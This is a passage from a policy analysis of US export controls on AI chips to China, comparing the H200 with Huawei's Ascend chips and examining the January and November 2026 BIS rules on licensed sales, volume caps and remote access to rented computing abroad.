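Networks, software and the processors in ordinary computers improved quickly. The government raised its limits in 1999 and twice in 2000. By August 2000 the limit for China and Russia was 28,000 Mtops for all buyers, about 144 times the 1991 level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 Mtops from parts that were easy to buy and needed no licence, and called the system of controlling individual machines ineffective.

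The figure of 70,000 overstates what such a cluster could do, for the reason the weather test showed. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the work that a supercomputer maker's software would automate. But they said people in China and India had the skill to build them. An advisory committee had looked at three replacements for Mtops, but according to GAO none would have solved the problem of clusters.

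In 2006, BIS replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, which adds up the speed of a computer's processors on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the total by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which traditional supercomputers used to work through long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors, so a computer that does a trillion operations a second scores 0.9 or 0.3. Ordinary processors usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed on scientific work, so the change made ratings of single machines more realistic. But buyers could still link several machines that were each below the limit.

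### Applying the method to AI chips

The search for a floor carries over to AI chips fairly well, although different products now set it. In 1995 China's own computers were too weak to matter. Today Huawei's Ascend 910C comes fairly close to the H200 in TPP, so the floor has to account for Chinese production as well as leakage. By the criteria of 1995, a single AI server would also be very hard to control. Goodman and colleagues thought that sales grew much larger once a computer cost under about half a million dollars, because many universities and company departments could then afford one. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid in October 2026, eight H200s cost about $490,000. But Goodman and colleagues considered systems costing over $10 million controllable when buyers installed only tens of them, and a cluster big enough to train a frontier model costs far more than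 that.

The ceiling is much harder to apply to AI chips. A weather forecast in 1995 needed a certain performance from one tightly connected machine, so officials could compare that need directly with a limit on machines. Training an AI model takes a minimum total of computing power but has no clear minimum for each chip, because a buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. A limit on individual chips therefore cannot separate possible military uses from impossible ones, as the 1995 limit was meant to do. It can only make some military uses slower and more expensive. The 1995 researchers saw some value in this, since they counted a policy as a success if it forced adversaries to accept greater cost, delay and uncertainty.

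Staying at the frontier of AI also takes more and more computing over time, whereas designing an F-117A never takes more than it did the first time. The gap above the floor could therefore last longer than it did for supercomputers. But a military unit may want one particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. The computing needed for that should fall as methods improve, so the gap for that ability may last no longer than it did for supercomputers.

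Evidence about China's military plans is better than it was in 1996. The PLA's procurement notices describe many of the projects that its units want AI chips for, which is roughly the information GAO's auditors found missing. The notices seldom specify the minimum computing power each project needs, and outsiders can't interview the engineers to find out.

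## Deciding what counts as a leap forward

The 1976 Pentagon task force wanted officials to refuse any export that would be a revolutionary advance for the receiving country. To apply that test to a chip, officials need a baseline to compare it with. People who argue about the H200 have used four: the best chip China can make, the best American chip it could already buy, the best American chip on sale, and the performance a particular military job needs. Much of their disagreement comes from choosing different baselines.

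### The H200 against four baselines

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Divided by the figures for other chips, those numbers give:

| Baseline | Chip | H200's TPP | H200's memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's best chip, December 2025 | Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| China's newest chip, end of 2026 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
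| Best chip already permitted | Nvidia H20 | 6.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Best American chip, December 2025 | Nvidia B300 | 0.28 times | 0.6 times |
| Best American chip, end of 2026 | Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) | 0.11 times | 0.2 times |

The H200 looks like a moderate improvement on Huawei's chips. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) gives it 32 per cent more processing power than the 910C, though higher estimates of the 910C's speed would reduce that to 24 per cent. The gap in practice is probably wider. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so by that measure it is at least two-thirds faster than the 910C. Huawei's engineers did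 much better than 60 per cent, but with a single model that they had tuned carefully.

Prices are another way to measure the difference. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,000 for each H200 it bought in October 2026. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which has half the H200's TPP and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. If that is roughly right, the university paid three times as much for a chip that is at most twice as good by either measure. The premium may partly reflect how hard either chip was to get and partly the value of Nvidia's software. Either way, comparing data sheets probably understates how much Chinese buyers want the H200.

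The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the comparison that makes the leap look largest. Critics have cited bigger numbers. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the H200 had nine times more processing power than American limits permitted, and a month later, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, that the new rule allowed chips 13 times more powerful than before. Both figures seem to use a baseline of 1,600 TPP, below which the 2023 rule did not restrict a chip, whatever its performance density. The H200 has 9.9 times that TPP, and the new ceiling of 21,000 is 13 times as high. Nvidia got the H20 above that baseline, to 2,368, only by spreading its computing over a large area of silicon, so the 6.7-fold figure is the better guide to what changed for Chinese buyers.

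However, the H200's advantage over the H20 nearly disappears for a buyer who wants to generate text, because its memory is only 20 per cent faster. According to McGuire, the licence requirement placed on the H20 in April 2025 covered any chip with a memory bandwidth above 1,100 GB/s, a limit that the Trump administration gave to chip companies privately. The H200's bandwidth is 4.4 times that limit.

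Supporters of the sales prefer to compare the H200 with the best American chips, which shows whether the United States would keep its lead in chips but not what a Chinese buyer would gain. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the H200 a "lagging" technology, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, notes that the H200 belongs to a family of chips that Nvidia launched in 2022 and has since replaced. By the end of 2026 the H200 had fallen further behind, with only about 11 per cent of the Rubin chip's TPP, compared with 28 per cent of the B300's.

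That gain depends on the job. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 36 hours on eight H200s and 47 hours on eight 910Cs, if both chips reached the same share of their peak speed. With DeepSeek's figure of 60 per cent, the 910Cs would need about 60 hours, so the H200s would save about a day for a laboratory that can get 910Cs. Eight H20s would need ten days.

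A frontier training run that needs 200,000 H200s would need roughly 250,000 to 330,000 of Huawei's chips or 1.3 million H20s instead. The H200 is a leap forward for this use if China cannot make or spare that many Huawei chips, and otherwise a convenience. An H200 has hundreds of times more computing power than is needed to spot vehicles from a drone, so a weaker chip would do.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

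Until 2022, American officials generally tried to keep a lead of one or two generations over China in important technologies, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. Phillips-Robins advised the Commerce Secretary on chips and AI from 2023 to 2025. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in fields including advanced chips.

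BIS carried out this policy by setting a fixed limit of about 4,800 TPP in 2022. A fixed limit produces a growing lead without anyone revising it. A chip at 4,800 had 30 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip in 2022, and has about 3 per cent of the Rubin chip's. Exporters also know which chips the limit covers, at least until the government changes it.

The policy withholds old chips as well as new ones. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire gives two reasons. A company can link large numbers of older chips into a data centre that can train the most advanced models. With more chips, Chinese companies could also start building data centres around the world to compete with American ones. The first reason bears directly on what the PLA could later adopt, while the second is mostly commercial.

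The weakness of a fixed limit is that China's own chips can overtake it. Huawei's 910C has about two and a half times the TPP at which the 2022 rule stopped exports, and the A100, which the rule blocks, is less than half as fast as the 910C. Refusing a Chinese company an A100 still hurts the company somewhat, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, but it also sends the company to Huawei. ITIF argued that the ban had been giving China exactly what it wanted. Once Chinese factories can fill the orders, a fixed limit at that level would mainly protect Huawei's sales.

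How soon that happens matters more if a war is near. Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in the same CFR article that commercial competition over AI will last a long time but that military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027, though it is unclear whether he intends to. On this view, a leap that Huawei could match in two years would still be worth preventing.

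### A set distance behind American chips

The Trump administration has returned to something like the older policy, often called relative advantage, which lets China buy American chips that are a certain distance behind the best. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* describes a plan to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art. The idea is that companies that can buy good American chips will stay "hooked" on them and have less reason to develop their own.

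An 18-month lag is fairly short. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip that old has nearly half the speed of the newest one. It is also unclear which release date to count from. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, 21 months before Trump approved it. But the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022.

The larger problem is that the limit rises with American progress, even if Chinese factories make none. If the administration applies an 18-month rule in early 2027, with Rubin as the state of the art, China could buy the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. Although the policy might look consistent in Washington, the B300 would give Chinese developers a much bigger leap than the H200, which had about 1.3 times the TPP of Huawei's best chip when Trump approved it. The B300 would have 3.5 times the TPP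 of the chip that Huawei plans to launch in early 2027, and seven times that of the 950DT.

McGuire warns that the January 2026 rule sets a dangerous precedent of this kind. Its reasoning, that older chips already on sale in the United States are fit to export, would apply equally well to the B300's family next year, even though the rule does not promise China better chips every year. The 1976 task force's test, which is how much the buyer would gain, avoids this problem.

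### A limit that moves with Chinese chips

The House select committee on China, which favours tighter controls, proposed a third approach in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 25 August 2025. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called it a rolling technical threshold. The United States would sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China can make at a commercially relevant scale (House Select Committee on China, 2025). BIS would define the limit by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. American intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and a separate cap would restrict the total computing power China could accumulate.

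Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without letting them build much better AI than Huawei's chips would allow. If China's own chips improved slowly, so would the American chips it could buy. Phillips-Robins and Tan support a slightly stricter version, in which the American chips sold to China would be no better than those widely available from Chinese makers.

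Finding the Chinese chip to match is harder. Huawei's plans show how much the limit would vary. The dates and speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The TPPs are calculated from the speeds using BIS's formula, except for the 910C's, which is an estimate.

| Huawei chip | Planned or actual date | TPP | Share of the H200's TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the H200's bandwidth |
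|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 12,000 to 12,800 | 0.8 | 3,200 | 0.7 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 0.3 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 9,600 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 | 2.0 | 2,400 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 3.5 | 14,400 | 3.0 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 7.1 | 38,400 | 8.0 |

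Huawei's newest chips have a lower TPP than the 910C. Epoch AI attributes this to Huawei's dependence on foreign parts for the 910C. A teardown of that chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, while for the 950 Huawei is expected to rely much more on the Chinese factory SMIC. Huawei therefore gave the 950 two smaller pieces of logic silicon, probably because smaller ones are less likely to contain a defect. If "chips that China can produce" excludes those made with foreign parts, the baseline in 2026 is a TPP of 8,000. If it includes them, the baseline is about 12,000. The H200 fails under either baseline, but an American company designing a chip for the Chinese market would need to know which one applies.

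Moolenaar did not say how much better a "marginal improvement" could be. If it meant 10 per cent, the limits in late 2025 would have been a TPP of at most about 14,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 3,500 GB/s. The H20 would have been far below the TPP limit but above the memory limit. The House Select Committee on China had opposed H20 sales the month before, and in its summary of the proposal, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, it said that chips like the H20 outperformed anything China could mass-produce. That was true of the H20's memory, but Huawei's 910C was about five times as fast at arithmetic. Once Huawei sells the 950DT in quantity, the H20 would meet the memory limit too.

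The four measures may also contradict one another. Huawei plans for the 960DT to have slightly more TPP than the H200, twice the memory bandwidth and more than twice the interconnect speed. On those three measures, the H200 would be legal to sell by early 2027. But the H200 has a performance density of 19.4, while the 910C's is about 9 and the 950's about 10, based on the sizes Epoch AI gives for Huawei's silicon. The 960's density will probably stay near 10, because Huawei will make it with the same process as the 950 and must get its extra speed mainly from more silicon. BIS would then have to refuse the H200 on density alone, even though the buyer could get a Huawei chip that was better in every way that affects its work. Measuring density helps stop manufacturers from splitting up a powerful chip, but it is a poor guide to whether the buyer gains anything.

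The limit would also depend on Huawei keeping to its published plans. In December 2025 McGuire wrote that Huawei would not match the H200 until the end of 2027, a reasonable estimate given Huawei's plan at the time. In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. On the new plan, the H200's advantage in TPP will have lasted about a year from when BIS began considering licences. But Huawei also said it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so the 960DT may not reach a "commercially relevant scale" for some time. Phillips-Robins and Tan stress that condition because Chinese companies could otherwise loosen American controls by unveiling a fast prototype.

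Even a perfectly set rolling threshold would be weak by itself, because when chips are scarce, a Chinese developer gains a great deal from a million extra chips that are no better than Huawei's. Both versions of the idea therefore also limit quantity.

### The January 2026 limits

Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200 is about 25 per cent below both limits.

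Officials presumably chose the H200 and MI325X first and then found limits that would fit them. BIS names both chips as examples in the rule, and President Trump had announced the H200 decision five weeks earlier. BIS does not explain in the rule why the limits are 21,000 and 6,500. A limit based on China's chips or on a military need would be unlikely to fall within about half a per cent of a product already on sale. BIS did much the same with the A100 in 2022, though its aim then was to stop sales of the chip.

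The limits were fitted to two products, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires that a chip was already commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip that falls just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20. An independent American laboratory must check the specifications, and the applicant must explain any changes to them since the chip's launch.

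*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the two limits as stand-ins for the ability to train advanced models. The limits omit density and interconnect speed, which matters for training. They also permit about a third more processing power than the H200 has, which helps only AMD. IAPS expects BIS to approve only the H200 and AMD's chip, because the tariff that collects the government's 25 per cent share covers no others.

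The administration based its case for selling China the H200 on Huawei's progress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), citing a person familiar with the deliberations, reports that officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. Trump concluded that H200 sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had judged Huawei's system, the CloudMatrix 384, to be as good as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. Sacks said that selling lagging chips was meant to take market share from Huawei.

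This argument compares one whole system with another, while the rule permits individual chips. The CloudMatrix 384 shows that Chinese engineers can get a great deal out of weaker chips, but each system takes up 384 Huawei chips that Chinese companies could have used elsewhere. On 12 December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick to question the comparison. The number of these systems Huawei can build probably matters more than whether they match Nvidia's.

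In the rule itself, BIS gave a different reason, writing that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. This is a very weak test of a leap, because China could improve enormously and still be behind.

McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent" because BIS accepts that the chips are dangerous and then creates a way to sell them. He expects that the rule's conditions would block most or all sales if officials enforced them strictly, and would not reduce the danger if officials enforced them loosely. Matt Pottinger, who had earlier campaigned against the H20, told a House hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended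 the sales in the administration's first public testimony on the new policy.

Critics have good evidence that the H200 is a leap forward for Chinese AI companies, but weaker evidence that it is one for the PLA, whose small orders suggest that its laboratories can do most of what they want on a few older chips. McGuire prefers to export no AI chips at all. That would prevent the military from benefiting indirectly from models that companies train on exported chips, but it gives up the attempt to decide which chips matter.

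McGuire also writes that the rule admits chips below either limit, but the regulation joins the two limits with "and", so a chip must be below both. McGuire's reading would admit a chip with a very high TPP and modest memory, which the actual rule excludes.

The limits do not constrain the administration much, though. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, describes the rule as a statement of current policy because officials can change it at any time or approve chips above the limits.

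### The B30A

The B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips designed for China, is a good test of these policies because the administration considered allowing its sale and decided against it. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trump considered Blackwell sales before approving the H200 instead.

Nvidia reportedly planned the B30A as half of a B300, with one piece of logic silicon instead of two. It would have had a TPP of about 28,000, nearly twice the H200's and about 2.2 times the 910C's. McGuire puts the H200's memory bandwidth at 20 per cent more than the B30A's, which implies 4,000 GB/s for the B30A.

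| Policy | B30A in December 2025 | B30A in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2023 | Refuse | Refuse |
| About 18 months behind the best American chip | Refuse, as a current generation | Allow |
| Slightly above China's best chip | Refuse | Allow on TPP and memory, refuse on density |
| January 2026 limits | Refuse on TPP | Refuse, unless BIS raises the limits |

All four policies led to the same result in December 2025, but the results diverge within two years, mostly because of the chips Nvidia and Huawei plan to release in the meantime. Huawei's 960PR should have a TPP of 32,000, more than that of Nvidia's B30A, but only because it does 4-bit arithmetic very quickly. Its 8-bit speed would give a TPP of 16,000. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models rather than train them, so a regulator who relied on TPP alone would wrongly conclude that Huawei had caught up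 in training.

The H200 reads data from memory faster than the B30A and would probably generate text faster for a single user. By approving the H200 and refusing the B30A, the Trump administration withheld the stronger chip for training but allowed sales of the stronger one for some kinds of inference. That choice makes sense if the main worry is Chinese frontier models, but it makes less sense if the worry is the PLA's use of models that already exist.

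Under McGuire's "or" reading, the B30A's specifications would also have qualified, because its memory bandwidth is well under 6,500 GB/s. The chip would still have failed the requirement that American customers could already buy it.

### Why leaps are hard to foresee

All of these policies assume that officials can tell in advance what a chip will make possible. Officials have often been wrong, partly because a chip becomes more useful as software improves. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), the Huawei executive Eric Xu credits DeepSeek with ways to train models using significantly less computing power. Better methods can also change which measure matters. Epoch AI notes that new algorithms might reduce the need for memory bandwidth and make cheaper, slower memory good enough. If that happened, BIS's limit of 6,500 GB/s would be a much weaker guide to what a chip can do,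 and China's memory shortage would hurt it less. American companies could use the same methods, so the gap between the countries might not close. But a PLA unit would still benefit if it needed only a certain ability and not an advantage over an American unit.

Some of the design work aims to make weak chips good enough. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many separate sections and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can put these sections on different chips, so that no single chip needs to hold or run much of the model. The chips then have to exchange many tiny messages, 96 per cent of which are only two bytes long, according to Huawei. How fast a chip can send messages therefore matters more than how much data its links can carry. That suits Huawei's designs, which connect thousands of modest chips.

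Huawei has built its strategy around large linked systems. Xu said in 2025 that mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, and that Huawei would use these systems to make up for it. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would contain 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, with the combined TPP of about 4,100 H200s. The one that Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips, equal to about 500 H200s. Epoch AI adds that data travelling between distant chips in such a system may have to pass through crowded shared links, so the total can be misleading. DeepSeek nevertheless plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Their combined TPP would match about 80,000 H200s, though an official assessing a single 950DT would find only about half the TPP of an H200.

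Limits on individual chips do not address this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, though few supporters of the controls expect them to do more than delay it.

Buyers also find uses for chips years after the sale. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it had imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. When officials allowed those sales, few people would have predicted that a small Chinese company would use the chips to build a model the PLA would want. Likewise, when BIS wrote the January 2026 limits, no AI model had broken into a network like the one AISI later built, but the Astra models had done so by December. Sellers cannot take back the chips they sell today, which will still be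 running when the next such surprise comes.

One response is to leave a wide margin and restrict chips whose dangers nobody can yet name. Another is to stop judging chips one at a time. BIS moved some way towards this in its November 2026 rule on remote access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

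That is about 760 H200s, 5,000 H20s or 86 Rubin chips, so redesigning the chip makes no difference. The total is also a much better guide to what a user can do. With 760 H200s running at 40 per cent of peak performance, a laboratory could fine-tune its 70-billion-parameter model in less than half an hour, but would need about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. A limit on the total can allow the first job while making the second impractical, provided that BIS knows how many chips a Chinese company is using and where they are.

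## Adding up licensed, rented and smuggled chips

The January 2026 rule might let China buy about 850,000 H200s, which together have the same TPP as about 250,000 B300s, a chip that BIS still refuses to license. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, and smugglers bring more into China. Rough estimates suggest that renting and smuggling have each supplied several times as much computing power as licensed sales.

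The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, so either chip counts here as one H200-equivalent.

### The cap on licensed sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule limits the number of chips exported to China as well as their performance. For each product, exports can total at most half the amount that American customers have bought for use in the United States.

Nvidia does not publish how many H200s it has sold, so Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security had to estimate the cap in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). They started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million for all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The H200 went on sale only in the second quarter of 2024, and they put its share at 2 million. They then assumed that American customers had bought 85 per cent of those, because in early 2025 the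 United States had 74.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power and all other countries except China had 11.5 per cent. Half of the American purchases gives the cap:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips

AMD's MI325X has its own allowance. AMD had sold the equivalent of about 97,000 H200s, so the same calculation adds about 41,000 H200-equivalents, bringing the total to roughly 890,000.

Both inputs could easily be wrong. If Nvidia sold 1.5 million H200s, the cap falls to about 640,000. If it sold 2 million but Americans bought only 75 per cent, the cap is 750,000. The 85 per cent figure is the less reliable input because it describes where AI chips of all kinds were, not where H200s went.

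American buyers had mostly moved on to newer chips by early 2025, so their total purchases of H200s will barely grow. The cap therefore works as a one-off allowance. CNAS points out that if American computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will widen. But each chip model that BIS approves gets its own allowance. Licensing all the chips that fall under the January limits, including the H100 and AMD's other models, would raise the total to about 2.3 million H200-equivalents. If BIS later raised the limits to include the B300's generation, the allowance would be much bigger still, because American companies have bought a huge number of those chips.

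An allowance of 890,000 is more than twice what Egan and Sanders expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026, the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s. They averaged SemiAnalysis's forecast of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, a number limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and Bloomberg's forecast of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a stronger Huawei chip. The reported plan for 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips comes to almost the same total, equivalent to about 380,000 H200s, if they are all Ascend 950s. The whole allowance would have given China enough chips for four training runs that each need 200,000 chips for three months.

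Another condition could make the cap irrelevant. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them. The H200 is made on the same TSMC production lines as Nvidia's better chips, and TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes about 60 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold all of its 2026 output. It is hard to see how an exporter could honestly certify this. If officials read the condition strictly, the real limit would be close to zero.

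### What reached China

BIS did not read the cap strictly. According to Business Today, it approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips, almost exactly the number Egan and Sanders thought the cap allowed.

Far fewer chips arrived, at first because of Beijing. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that H200s could not enter the country. The government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for universities and research, but it published no formal ban. Egan and Sanders thought this ambiguity helped Beijing, whether or not officials intended it, because it led uncertain Chinese buyers to order from Huawei.

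In July 2026 American officials were still saying that "very few" H200s had gone to China. That was probably accurate, but it was out of date within weeks. China first allowed the sales in the quarter that ended in July, when they made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to the company's accounts. In the next quarter, to the end of October, Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, or about 2.2 per cent of data-centre revenue.

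At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion in revenue represents 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. The percentages imply total data-centre revenue of about $109 billion. If the previous quarter's total was no higher, H200 sales to China in that quarter were under $1.1 billion, or at most another 44,000 chips. By this rough estimate, China bought 80,000 to 140,000 H200s from Nvidia, about a tenth to a sixth of the cap. Several companies shared these chips, and even if one company had all 140,000, it would fall short of the 200,000 needed for a frontier training run.

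Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the company had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved. In the first year of the policy, Beijing and Nvidia limited the trade much more than the 50 per cent cap did.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without owning chips or having them in China. It can rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its training data there over the internet, and bring back the trained parameters, which fit on an ordinary hard drive.

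Until November 2026 this appeared to be legal. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Demand moved accordingly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and data centres there sold the computing power on to China. (Some of the chips probably went on to China too.)

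ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Among the chips China could use to train its most advanced models, the share was about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. That is nine to fifteen times the licensed H200s. The rented share is higher for training because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

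The estimate comes from a model and has changed a lot. In April the same analysts had put renting at more than a third of China's computing power, but they lowered this to a fifth using a new model of the Chinese supply. There is separate evidence that Chinese developers depend on chips they can't lawfully buy. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled these chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* notes that B300s also turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company.

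Renting chips to Chinese companies has one advantage for the United States over selling them. The chips stay outside China, where American officials can put pressure on their owners and end the arrangement. But officials can't take back a model that a Chinese company has already trained.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau gives military reasons for controlling rented computing power. It writes that access on this scale can train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout, because a presidential order has replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents.)

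The licence requirement applies when a supplier knows that Chinese companies have or will have access to more than 12 million TPP at a foreign data centre. That limit is just under 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The National Law Review equates it to 95 servers of eight chips each, 223 B300s, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

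The limit is far too low for frontier training but about 95 times what a military laboratory needs for fine-tuning. The rule therefore affects almost only the indirect route to the PLA.

Lawyers disagree on whose computing power counts towards BIS's limit of 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that all the covered companies receive at one data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, meaning a company together with its affiliates. BIS's introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which doesn't settle the question. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s in the same building, each would use 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together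 they would use 79 million. The operator would need a licence under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's.

BIS has covered several ways round the limit:

- **Split sites.** Separate data centres count as one if a network links them so that they work as a single system.
- **Ownership.** The limit applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary is.
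- **Middlemen.** It also applies if a customer from elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- **Later changes.** If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has bought its chips, its owner needs a licence then.

Exporters have to ask data centres how they screen their own customers. If a data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. BIS will review applications case by case.

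The rule does not cover two kinds of computing power. One is anything inside the United States, since a chip that never leaves the country is not an export. So a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. The other is computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a system qualifies only if its makers designed it exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things and its users do nothing else with it. Software that generates text or images does not qualify, and operators must report to BIS what they provide.

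The recommender exemption could be very large. ByteDance, for example, is both one of the world's biggest users of recommendation software and a leading developer of language models. It could rent 50,000 H100s for recommendations without a licence, yet the same chips could train Llama 3.1 405B in about three weeks. BIS would have to trust the operator's report that nobody had done so. The exemption's status is also a little uncertain because, as Katten notes, another passage of the rule's introduction says operators of such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

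The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports, which should give officials a running count they did not have before. Holland & Knight says shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless everyone involved is on a list of approved companies.

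It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. For years it held that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and it backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it that authority. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill, but it has sat in the Senate for more than ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

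BIS also maintains that some renting was illegal all along. Its 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and BIS now reads those words to cover any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. The National Law Review sharply criticises this reading, since many companies had built their businesses on the opposite understanding. Nvidia seems to be taking the half-use test seriously, as it has told data centres that 51 per cent of their business must come from customers who are not Chinese. That would satisfy the half-use test but not the new limit, because an operator with 20,000 H100s could still let Chinese customers use 9,800 of them, about 13 times as many as the new rule allows without a licence.

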